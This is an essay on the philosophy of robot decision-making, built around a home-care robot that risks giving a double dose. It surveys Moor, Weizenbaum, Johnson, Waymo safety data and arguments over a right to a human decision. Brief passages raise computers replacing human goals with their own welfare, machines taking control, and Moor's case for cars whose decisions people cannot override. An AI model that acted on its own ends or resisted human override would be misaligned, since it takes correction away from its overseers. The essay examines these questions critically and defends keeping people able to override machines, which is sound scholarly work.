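# Whether robots should make decisions, and when people should be free to overrule them

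## What it means for a robot to decide

The ethics of robot decision-making is the study of which choices people may hand over to machines, on what terms, and who may take those choices back. It draws on moral philosophy, law, engineering and the psychology of people who work with automation. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher James Moor disagreed about which decisions people should leave to computers. Driverless cars, surgical robots and weapons that select their own targets have since made the question practical.

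The debate centres on two claims. The first is that robots should decide only with the informed consent of the people affected, and only in bounded contexts, meaning sets of tasks and conditions that someone has laid down in advance. The second is that people should remain free to choose when an algorithm meets a situation its makers did not foresee. Serious opponents of both claims think that a machine that decides better than a person should make the decision, and that sometimes nobody should be able to overrule it.

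One useful test case is a home-care robot that takes one dose of medicine from a locked drawer every evening at eight and brings it to a patient who lives alone. This goes well for months. Then one night a visiting nurse comes at seven and gives the patient the evening dose from her own bag. The robot has a clock and a schedule, but its program includes nothing about nurses, so at eight it opens the drawer to get a second dose.

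We can naturally say either that a robot made a bad decision or that it decided nothing and simply ran. Choosing the second description does not settle what anyone may trust a robot with. People who choose it often think it does, and their mistake is not obvious.

### Robots, algorithms and the people around them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines robots as physical machines that move. Their sensors register the surroundings, and their actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel, exert force on them. This definition includes driverless cars but excludes chatbots. It doesn't require intelligence, since typical industrial robots follow a fixed script with very little sensing and no learning.

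A 2017 UNESCO report, quoted in Tasioulas's *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, defines robots more demandingly than the encyclopedia does. It requires mobility, interactivity, communication and autonomy, which it explains as the ability to "think" and make their own decisions without direct external control. Including decision-making in the definition is awkward when the dispute is over whether robots make decisions at all, so the encyclopedia's less demanding notion is the safer starting point.

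An algorithm is a set of rules, usually carried out by a computer, for solving a problem. Tasioulas divides algorithms roughly into two kinds. With a top-down algorithm, programmers fix the rules beforehand and the robot's behaviour is highly predictable. A bottom-up algorithm changes with experience, and even its programmers may be unable to predict what it will do next. For example, DeepMind's system for playing Atari games found scoring strategies that surprised its builders. The care robot, which follows a clock and a schedule, is top-down.

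How much a robot decides depends as much on the people around it as on its program. People may have to approve each act, so that the care robot messages the patient's daughter and keeps the drawer shut until she approves. They may only supervise, so that the robot opens the drawer at eight unless the daughter, watching on her phone, stops it. Or no one may be involved, and the robot opens the drawer on its own. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, gives real examples: a car that has to seek input from a human operator before it acts, a test car with a safety driver on board, and weapons that, in the words of a US Defense Department directive, pick and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Wheeler also points out that a car that must always ask first defeats the purpose of a driverless car, while one that need not ask brings safety risks and makes it unclear whom to blame.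 Much the same program could run under all three arrangements, so nobody can tell from the code alone how involved people are.

### Deciding, and having the power to decide

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, began by distinguishing two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, however the selection came about, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out what the options are, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis. Moor considered an objector who accepts that computers make decisions in the narrow sense, since a person can also decide by flipping a coin, but denies that they make decisions in the broad sense.

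Moor's answer was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. Samuel reckoned that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which at three choices per nanosecond would take 10²¹ centuries. So the program does roughly what a person does. It looks a few moves ahead, rates the positions it could reach, and picks a move. The rating comes from a polynomial, which in its simplest form looks like this:

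score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the board, a configuration of pieces and squares, and each w is that feature's weight. The program adjusts the weights and tries out other features from a stockpile by playing many games, sometimes against itself. It started as a poor player and went on to beat a human champion. Moor called this a paradigm of decision-making in the broad sense. He didn't think the use of a polynomial counted against this, because a person could choose moves by the same formula, only more slowly.

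This broad sense is close to the account that Herbert Simon, a founder of both organisation theory and artificial intelligence, gave of human decisions. *Making Choices Rational* (Meyer and Werner, 2024) sets out his three steps: list the alternatives, work out what follows from each, and compare the results. It also notes that this is only one account of deciding. James March, another organisation theorist, thought people in organisations often follow a "logic of appropriateness" instead, asking what kind of situation they are in, what their role is, and which rule fits. By March's standard, the care robot goes wrong by applying a good rule in a situation the rule does not fit, which has little to do with failing to compare consequences.

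Moor thought a decision-maker need not be conscious. He argued that people choose food and clothes with little idea why, and that a driver in heavy traffic can make many complex decisions while thinking about something else. These examples show that beings who are conscious much of the time can make some decisions unconsciously, but they don't show whether something that is never conscious could make any. McCall, in *Decision*, held that the whole activity of weighing courses of action and then deciding on one sets humans, or at least humans and the higher animals, apart from other creatures. The two sides dispute whether Samuel's program "weighs" anything in that sense.

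Moor's other distinction, between the ability to decide and the power to decide, has lasted better. Someone might object that people make all the decisions and merely use computers to make them. Moor replied that this confuses the two. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which requires authority and the right position and comes from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision-maker.

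A robot can also have more power than ability. The care robot has the power to give medicine because the family gave it access to the drawer, but it has almost no ability to work out whether a dose is due. Moor concluded that delegating decision-making power means delegating control, and that people who refuse to say that computers decide tend to underestimate how much control they have given away.

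### The view that machines only calculate

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that could imitate a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily its users confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that machines can decide but not that they can choose. Instrumental reason can make decisions, he wrote, but "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing", a line Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*. A short summary of the book by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down, and choosing as the product of judgment, which takes in emotions and can compare apples with oranges without first quantifying each.

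Samuel's checkers program scores everything numerically with a polynomial, so Weizenbaum could accept every fact Moor gives about the program and treat it as evidence for his own side. By 1987 he was also stricter about vocabulary. He complained that computer scientists speak far too readily of systems that understand, see and decide, and that this dulls their sense of what their work is for. He feared that saying a machine "decides" would make it seem more capable than it is, and he could be right about that even if Moor was also right to fear that avoiding the word would hide the control people were giving away.

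Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgment in a 2019 book. He calls what AI does reckoning, which Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, describes as the outcome of a sequence of calculations, sometimes a very sophisticated one. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith's objection is that machines lack any commitment to getting things right, whereas Weizenbaum's objections included their lack of feeling, which Smith's dispassionate judgment does not require.

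People, too, sometimes reckon instead of using judgment. Malik (2020), in *artificial intelligence and human judgment*, applied the distinction between reckoning and judgment to government ministers who said during the coronavirus pandemic that they were merely "following the science", as though science could settle a political choice. A nurse who works down a list without looking up is also reckoning. But Malik argued that people have the capacity for judgment even when they fail to use it, and that this is why we hold people, and not machines, morally accountable.

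The most exact version comes from the philosopher Deborah Johnson. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), lists five conditions that philosophers usually place on an action:

1. The agent has mental states, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. That event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

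Computers meet the last four conditions fairly easily, since a signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine. They fail the first because they lack an intending to act, which Johnson says arises from freedom. If John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand, but only John shoots, the difference between them is John's intending to act.

An obvious reply is that some learning systems are also non-deterministic. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether their indeterminism resembles human freedom in the respect that matters. This is a fair point, but it supports only agnosticism about whether computers can be moral agents on their own, not her conclusion that they never can be.

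Johnson's positive claim, that computers are moral entities though not moral agents, holds up better. She argues that they are moral entities because people made them to behave in certain ways and put them where they are. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, no one is controlling it at that moment, but the death is not a natural accident, because the intentions of the designer and of the soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it went off. Johnson treats a program that learns as it goes in the same way. If neither its designer nor its user knows precisely what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people, and the program's learning does not end their part in what it does.

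### Four machines

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. One could say that it selects a course of action, and so decides in the narrow sense. It has no alternatives to investigate and nothing to weigh, so Moor need not count it as a decision-maker in the broad sense, and nobody on the other side will want to credit it with judgment. But it controls the heating, which is a serious matter in a frail person's flat in January. The care robot is much closer to the thermostat than to Samuel's program.

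Moor accepts that the checkers program makes decisions and his opponents do not, and the facts about the program will not change either side's mind. Part of the reason, as Moor saw, is that a computer can nearly always be said to decide on the same basis as a person or on a different one, depending on how one describes what it does. The checkers program looks ahead, as human players do, but it also scores positions with a polynomial, which human players do not normally do.

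A driverless car joining a busy road has to estimate the speed of the oncoming traffic, predict how entering each of several gaps would turn out, and take one. This is deciding in the broad sense, and Moor's distracted driver does much the same job. Smith's standard gives an odd result here, because the distracted human is not exercising judgment at that moment either. Malik would distinguish the two because the human could have stopped to think, and other people can demand an explanation from the human afterwards.

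A self-driving car may also be able to make a decision but lack the power to carry it out, which can be fatal. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the investigators' preliminary findings, which Wheeler recounts, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But automatic emergency braking was unavailable in self-driving mode because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically.

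The hardest case is a robot that runs on a present-day language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever it is given in a plausible way. Engineers give the model an instruction along with what the robot's cameras show, and other software turns the steps the model writes into movements. A robot like this in charge of the evening medicine might overlook the nurse's note on the table. Or it might notice the note, write down some options (bring the dose, wait, call the nurse), weigh the danger of a double dose against that of a missed one, and call the nurse.

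If it does ring, it has decided in the broad sense, and it has done so in full sentences. But the written reasons may not be what produced the action. People are in that position more often than they like to think, and Moor mentions the money that companies spend on finding influences that buyers never notice. The language model also casts doubt on the idea that machines can compare things only by assigning them numbers. It compares the two dangers in words, as a nurse might, while its hardware multiplies numbers. Moor's remark about levels of description applies more strongly here than it did to checkers.

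Tasioulas advised caution with words like "decision" and "autonomy" partly because AI systems, unlike people, could not reason about which final ends were worth pursuing. Language models can now write pages of such reasoning on request. This would probably not change Smith's view, because his condition was ethical commitment, and a model can write that a double dose would be wrong without being committed to anything. It is hard to say what evidence would prove such commitment, which makes his condition difficult to refute and also difficult to use when deciding whether to install the robot.

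### What the answer leaves open

Even if Weizenbaum, Smith and Johnson are right that robots cannot really decide, it does not follow that robots should control nothing important. That conclusion also requires the premise that only something capable of judgment should control things that matter, which hardly anyone believes. Weizenbaum did not. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes a passage in which he called keeping an aeroplane on a predetermined course an appropriate job for an automatic pilot, and reserved his doubts for a machine that interviews psychiatric patients. The automatic pilot exercises no more judgment than the interviewing machine, so the difference between them has to do with the task and the people involved.

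If Moor is right that robots make decisions, that doesn't show whether they should be allowed to. A competent stranger on the bus can decide whether the patient should take her tablet, but that ability gives the stranger no authority over her medicine.

People can hand over control to a robot that only follows its program, as Johnson's landmine shows. Wheeler makes a similar point by separating two kinds of autonomy. The demanding kind belongs to an agent that can form and revise a plan for its own life, and no care robot needs it. The mild kind requires only that people give a system significant control within its domain. This is enough to raise the ethical questions about cars, surgery and weapons, and it also raises them about a robot that dispenses medicine on a fixed schedule.

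Responsibility depends less than one might expect on whether we say that a robot "decides". Weizenbaum worried in 1972 that no human would be responsible anymore for "what the machine says". Moor insisted that computers make decisions, but he thought they were only causally responsible for them, not legally or morally. People therefore had a continuing duty to check the machine's competence and to ask why it should be deciding at all. Johnson denies that computers can act alone, and she too directs the moral questions to the designer and the user. In the case of the double dose, both Moor and Johnson would ask who wrote a schedule with no way to record a dose given by someone else, and who left the robot unsupervised with the drawer.

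The difference between reckoning and judgment matters in one kind of argument. If a patient has a claim to another person's judgment about some part of her care, then reckoning cannot meet that claim, however accurate it becomes. But this is an argument about what people owe one another, and it needs a separate defense because it does not follow from a definition of "decide".

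## Whether a machine that decides better should decide

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be correct. He still thought that nobody ought to give them such work, because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer.

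In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. However a computer comes by its intelligence, that intelligence is alien to genuine human concerns.
2. So the basis of its decisions about people never suits the human setting of those decisions.
3. Nobody should accept a decision about a person that rests on such a basis, even if the decision is correct.
4. So people should not give computers the work of judging or treating people.

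Weizenbaum compared the computer to an outsider who has to decide a matter in another culture. Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An outsider may decide badly because he doesn't know the place, but other people can tell him about it. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor allowed that there could be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to decide, but he denied that an informed outsider must be incompetent.

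Moor also found Weizenbaum's word "bases" unclear. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons the computer could give, and Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either. A computer might one day support its verdicts with detailed precedents, or even with a superb theory of justice. Moor thought this might never happen, but that only evidence could settle whether it would.

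This is a good answer to the claim that a computer must remain an outsider, but a weaker one to the claim that people should refuse even a correct decision if its basis is alien. Weizenbaum had conceded that the machine might be right, so proof of its competence would give him little reason to change his mind. A defendant sentenced by a flawless machine could still complain that no person had considered her case, and whether her complaint is good depends on what dignity and respect require.

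### How to tell whether a machine is competent

Moor treated competence as the ability to perform at a given level, so it is assessed by looking at performance. What to look for depends on the standards. Under clear standards, people can classify every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. In horse betting, for example, a bettor's record of picking winners matters much more than whether she can explain her picks. Samuel's checkers program also plays under clear standards, but Moor did not think that beating one champion established its competence, which would take a long record against a variety of opponents.

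When standards are fuzzy, at least some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. Choosing a career is like this for many people, and so is grading. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades are correct, but a colleague can read the reasons for each one. As standards get fuzzier, we can learn less from a record of past decisions, and the justifications matter more.

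Moor's example of a machine that could justify its decisions was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. Physicians often had to choose a drug before anyone had positively identified the bacteria, and not all of them were specialists. MYCIN had over 200 rules, each linking a set of preconditions to a conclusion or an action. It prompted the physician for laboratory results, then for details such as the patient's allergies and kidney function, and recommended a treatment. Because it worked by these rules, it could show why a piece of information was needed or how it had reached a conclusion, so a physician could check its advice without knowing its overall record.

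In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because experts also disagree about some treatments, and Moor did not report how often they would have accepted a colleague's recommendation.

A robot that runs on a language model is harder to judge by its justifications than MYCIN was. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice. A language model's explanations may have no such link to its decisions, so good reasons for one decision are weaker evidence that the next will be sound. Moor's advice to look inside a machine when it cannot supply a justification that matters applies to language models, and so does his warning that a program that generally performs well may have hidden bugs. He thought that looking inside was unnecessary in principle, though, since we often judge other people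 competent from their performance alone.

Moor meant his test to restrain enthusiasts as well as to answer Weizenbaum. In 1979, he thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decisions. He argued that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at the decision in question. A company spokesman might announce that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff when all it has done is find the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The computer may be competent at that, but it has not worked out whether the company should lay anyone off.

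### Three rules that Moor rejected

Who should decide depends on more than competence. Moor considered three general rules for keeping decisions away from computers, called them "dubious maxims", and gave a counterexample to each.

One plausible rule is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, since people enjoy making many of the decisions that affect their lives. A computer could competently decide which shoe someone should put on first in the morning, but this would make that person's life worse. However, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make certain medical decisions, even ones people want to make, if it could make them far better and so save many lives and prevent much suffering.

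The example is less decisive than it looks, because Moor did not say which people want to decide. A patient's wish to decide whether to have an operation counts for much more than a doctor's wish to make the diagnosis, which counts for little against a patient's life. A computer's excellent record of keeping patients alive does not show that it can predict which side effects this patient would accept in order to live longer.

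Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor replied that some factory work and long space voyages are so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to use computers and accept somewhat worse decisions. So he did not think that the better decision maker should always decide. Whether the trade is acceptable depends a good deal on who bears the consequences of the worse decisions. A factory owner who spares workers a tedious inspection job may lose money on faulty parts. But if a care home spares its staff the night rounds by using a less attentive robot, the residents bear the risk.

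The remaining rule is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor found it the most reasonable of the three, especially given the stories in which computers take control and enslave people, but he offered a counterexample about driving.

### The car that nobody can overrule

Moor asked his readers to suppose that when people drive, accidents kill tens of thousands, injure hundreds of thousands and destroy millions of dollars' worth of property. In his example, computers drive more efficiently for people's transport needs, with substantially fewer deaths and injuries and less damage, but the accident rate rises sharply when people override their driving decisions. Under those circumstances, he concluded, there is a persuasive moral and prudential argument for having computers drive and not allowing people to override them.

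In 1979 this was supposition, but driverless cars now have crash records. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article, reports an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers.

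Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and miles travelled in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The company acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small, with San Francisco at 35% fewer.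 Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so much of the record may come from cars that differ from today's.

Even with these cautions, the figures are good evidence for Moor's supposition that computers can drive more safely than people. They are not evidence for his supposition about overrides, because these cars had no human driver to override them. Remote staff can step in when a car has trouble, so the figures measure how safely the cars drive with that help available.

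Deciding whether to lock the controls requires knowing how the car and the passenger would each perform in the moments when the passenger would take over. A low average crash rate cannot make up for the lack of that evidence. If passengers would take the controls 1,000 times a year and crash on 20 of those occasions, and the car would have crashed on only 5, then locking the controls prevents 15 crashes a year. But passengers might act mostly when they can see that the car is heading into trouble. The car might then have crashed on 40 of those occasions, and locking the controls would cause 20 extra crashes a year. The car's average crash rate over many millions of miles could be almost the same in both cases.

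IIHS points out that drivers must supervise partly automated cars at all times, but monotony can make them less attentive, and many trust the technology too much. This is mostly a reason to expect drivers not to step in when they should. Moor's argument depends instead on drivers stepping in and making things worse, and only trials in which people are free to take over can measure how often that happens.

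Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that a person at the wheel might well have prevented. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had done the same after similar incidents in May, but its corrections then did not solve the problem. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The crash figures leave out freeways, so these incidents do not contradict them, but they do show why a good record on city streets is not a reason to trust the car everywhere.

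The ban was also an override, but of a kind that Moor's example does not cover. It may be dangerous for a passenger to seize the wheel at sixty miles an hour, but a regulator does not create the same danger by taking a whole fleet off the freeway after studying what went wrong. Even if Moor's example persuades someone to remove the steering wheel, it gives them no reason to take away the regulator's power to ban the fleet.

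### The one thing computers should never decide

Moor generally thought people should let computers decide wherever this better promotes human values and goals, but he held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which should take priority. By these he meant such things as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. We judge other decisions by these values, and by definition we have no further values by which to judge the values themselves. Moor argued that because we want computers to work for our ends, we have to prevent them from replacing those ends with others, such as the welfare of computers at the expense of ours.

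His competence test also gives this limit some support. We could not use a machine's record to establish that it had chosen the right ultimate values, because we would need those values to judge the record. Nor could the machine justify them by appealing to anything more basic. The same is true of people, so it doesn't follow that people would choose better. But it does mean that we cannot justify letting a machine choose our values by showing that it chooses them better than we do.

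Moor thought the limit would rule out very little, since our basic values stay fairly constant and we rarely decide to change them. Deborah Johnson (2025) disagrees. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she argues that we cannot keep computers from choosing human values and goals, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision-making.

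Braking in a driverless car is a simple example of this. If the car brakes hard at every faint sign of a pedestrian, it will be slow, uncomfortable and sometimes dangerous to whoever is behind it, but if it waits until it is certain, it will hit more people. Any threshold between these extremes trades some delay and discomfort for less risk to pedestrians, and so gives some values priority over others. Uber's engineers faced this trade-off when they worried about false alarms from emergency braking. If a car learns its threshold from millions of examples, an engineer may never choose it.

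Moor could answer that the car only applies people's values and does not choose them. That is convincing if engineers set the threshold, or if they examined what the car had learned and accepted it, but much less so if nobody knows what the threshold is. Johnson seems to be right that nobody can keep to Moor's limit as worded, because it covers priorities among values as well as the values themselves. A more modest rule could still require people to find out what trade-offs a machine makes and keep the power to change them. To follow that rule, someone has to examine the machine, because forbidding it to do something would not reveal its trade-offs.

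### Machines with moral skills

If machines will trade one value against another anyway, perhaps engineers should build them to do it well. The field of machine ethics aims to do this. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) distinguish between implicitly ethical machines, whose designers built them to avoid unethical consequences, and explicitly ethical machines, whose designers built them to behave ethically. A cash machine that pays out the correct sum is implicitly ethical. It does what an honest bank teller would do, but nothing in its program represents honesty. An explicitly ethical machine represents moral considerations in some form, weighs them and acts on the result.

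van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons that machine ethicists give for building explicitly ethical machines and found none of them good enough. They argued that a machine can work where lives are at stake without having a moral role. Corti, for example, is a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a risk of heart attack. The operator still decides what to do. In the same way, a care home expects a therapy dog to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

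For machines that could hurt people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend familiar solutions, such as guards on lawnmowers, sensors in elevator doors, and restrictions on where people may use a machine. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next. This causes no moral problem, because it can only play Go.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they think safety is not enough for some other machines. A robot would count as safe if it never pushed anyone into a river, even if it never pulled anyone out. A robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for everyone has to put one patient's safety ahead of another's. And a care robot that aims only at safety might try to make a patient take medicine she has chosen not to take. Formosa and Ryan would have machines make moral judgments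 in such cases only when there is a good reason not to leave the judgment to a person, such as a lack of time.

That condition matters because time is short in only some of these cases. For the patient at home who refuses her tablet, Formosa and Ryan point to EthEl, a system by the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson that weighs the harm of a missed dose against respect for the patient's choice. But a robot without any moral skills could put the tablet back and call the nurse, who can talk to the patient. A car that is about to hit someone has no time to call anybody. Formosa and Ryan's case is much stronger there, although an opponent could still reply that the engineers made the moral decision months earlier, when they programmed the car.

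Both pairs of writers discuss a car that won't start if it detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. A woman who has had a few drinks at home needs the car to escape from a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the example to show how hard it is to say what the car should do, and so how risky it is to let machines police their own use. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple car will strand her no matter how much danger she is in, which is hardly better. They are right that the simple car also carries out a moral choice, and here a bad one. But drunk drivers could lie to a car that makes exceptions based on what drivers tell it, so a fair comparison has to include them too.

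The two sides also disagree about whether machines could be morally better than people. Formosa and Ryan imagine a driver who must either swerve into a tree and die or carry straight on and kill a child. The driver has no time to think and acts on instinct, whereas a car might have time to weigh the moral considerations explicitly. They conclude that the car could act more morally than the driver. This conclusion is hasty, because explicit reasoning can be bad. They themselves describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness, and they call its judgment simplistic.

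Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that there is no agreed standard for calling a machine morally better. If a car drives off a cliff and kills its one passenger to save five people in another car, not everyone will agree that it decided correctly. In Moor's terms, the standards are fuzzy. EthEl's designers reasonably dealt with this by relying on experts' judgments. But if agreement with the experts is the standard, a machine cannot score higher than they do. It can only apply their judgment faster, more consistently, or in places where there is no expert, though that could still save many lives.

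Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have another objection, which would apply even if the machine were a better judge. Following Aristotle, they suggest that practice in making moral decisions may be part of a good human life, and that people who hand these decisions over could lose the skill. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of skill seriously, but think it would be "morally perverse" to refuse better decision-makers just so we could keep making worse choices ourselves. Their argument is persuasive when other people would suffer from the worse choices, since a patient shouldn't die to give her doctor practice. It is less persuasive about a choice like how to vote, which Formosa and Ryan would leave to people, perhaps with a machine as an adviser.

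The loss of moral skill should also worry someone who cares only about results. Moor relied on people to keep checking whether a computer is competent. When the standards for a decision are fuzzy, they do this by judging the computer's reasons. If people stopped making moral decisions themselves, they would probably get worse at telling when a machine's reasons were bad.

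## Decisions that people are owed from another person

Here, a flawless sentencing machine is one whose every sentence a panel of excellent judges would endorse. If a defendant sentenced by such a machine has a good complaint, it is that she had a right to a human decision. This right is a claim that another person make certain decisions about her, even if a machine would decide as accurately.

Hardly anyone thinks this right covers every decision. The patient with the evening tablets has no reason to care whether a person or a clock determines that it is eight o'clock, but she may care a great deal who decides that she can no longer live at home. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, draws a similar contrast between diagnosing cancer, where accuracy may be all that matters, and sentencing criminals. He argues that with a robot judge we would lose the reciprocity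 among fellow citizens that he considers central to the rule of law, even if the robot were less biased and more consistent than human judges. His earlier *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* allowed that it could make sense for people to value having human judges even if the sentences were somewhat worse overall.

It also quotes a Guardian report about Harry, a 24-year-old looking for work in shops, who was completing four or five automated screening tests a week and was often rejected instantly. Some test providers offered to delay the rejection email, presumably so that applicants would think a person had spent time on them. The delay would be pointless if applicants did not care whether a person had looked at their applications. But people do not have a right to everything they care about, so a right to a human decision needs further argument.

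### Bearing the moral weight

In 2026, the philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, offered one. It concerns decisions that can change someone's life, made by people who already have duties to her, such as her judge or her doctor. It goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply as human moral agents.
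2. Judges, doctors and others in similar roles have duties to the particular people they decide about, and these include showing them this respect.
3. When the stakes are high, showing it requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision. That person endorses the judgment as her own, knows what it will mean for this particular life, and takes responsibility for it.
4. A machine cannot bear the moral weight, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
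5. So when a judge or doctor leaves such a decision to a machine, the person affected does not get the respect she is entitled to, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

One of the two harms Susienka describes is that the person judged loses recognition. At what may be the worst moment of her life, nobody with power over her has considered her situation and taken responsibility for the decision. This objection applies even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike the common complaint that nobody is accountable when a machine goes wrong.

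The other harm is to the people who hand the decision over. A judge who sentences people herself repeatedly faces the question of whether the law is just. If a machine does the sentencing, she and her fellow citizens get less practice at asking that question. They may also lose what the philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility", roughly the sense that they have a real part in shaping their society.

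Whether the third premise holds depends largely on what "bearing the weight" means. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold", which suggests that the judge has to feel something. But it is odd to say a defendant has a claim on the judge's feelings. A judge hearing her thousandth burglary case may feel very little and still listen, think and choose a fair sentence, and it is hard to see how she has wronged the defendant.

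More plausibly, the judge has to make the judgment her own and be ready to answer for it to the person in front of her. Machines can still advise her, since she can think over a program's advice and then endorse it. Susienka doubts that people who supervise machines will often do this, given the pressure on them to go along with the output. She borrows the legal scholar Karen Yeung's description of such supervisors as "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

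The fourth premise is safer for now. A language model can write a thoughtful message to a woman who is going to prison, but that doesn't prove it has taken responsibility for sending her there, and Susienka worries that people could be deceived into thinking it has. She also suggests that even a machine that could take responsibility would lack the relationship that gives a judge her duties. This is less convincing, because a human judge may also have no relationship with the defendant until the court assigns her the case. If a machine really could take responsibility, it is not clear why a court couldn't assign it a case too.

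### Whether dignity favours a human judge

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined the main justifications for a right to a human decision and rejected all of them as general grounds. Several of his objections would hold even if the machine were flawless. Huq argues against the right, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it.

Susienka objects that a machine would judge her by data about people who resemble her in a few respects, when she deserves a judgment about her own case. Huq replies that a machine can consider evidence about the individual, and that human judges also generalise. But he does see a real difference between kinds of evidence. He gives the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably believe that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of reason, because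 her belief depends on what the screen actually shows.

Huq accepts that this difference can matter when a court decides whether someone committed an offence, because punishing people on bare statistics does not deter them. It matters less for bail, which rests on a prediction. In both cases, though, the argument is about which evidence to use, since a human judge could convict someone on bare statistics and a programmer could build a machine that never did.

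Huq also denies that dignity always favours a human decision-maker. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, rank her in a few minutes, and take a dislike to her. A machine would spare her that. Tasioulas similarly suggests that an elderly person who needs help with bathing may find a robot less embarrassing. Susienka could answer that being spared embarrassment is not the same as being recognised, which seems right for a prison sentence. But many people would probably be happy to go without recognition when making a routine benefit claim.

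Huq also disputes the idea that the state owes people reasons. Officials often give none, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that a machine's decisions have human reasons behind them, because people chose its goal and its training data. But they made those choices beforehand, without knowing about the particular defendant. Legislators also set speed limits without knowing the individual drivers, and few drivers feel disrespected by that. So if there is a right to a human decision, it has to be limited to cases where the law leaves something to decide about the individual.

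Huq would not use a machine in many of those cases either. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and that many questions in court have one. But he sees this as a limit of the technology, so his objection would no longer apply if it became possible "to settle morals by machine", whereas Susienka would keep human judges even then.

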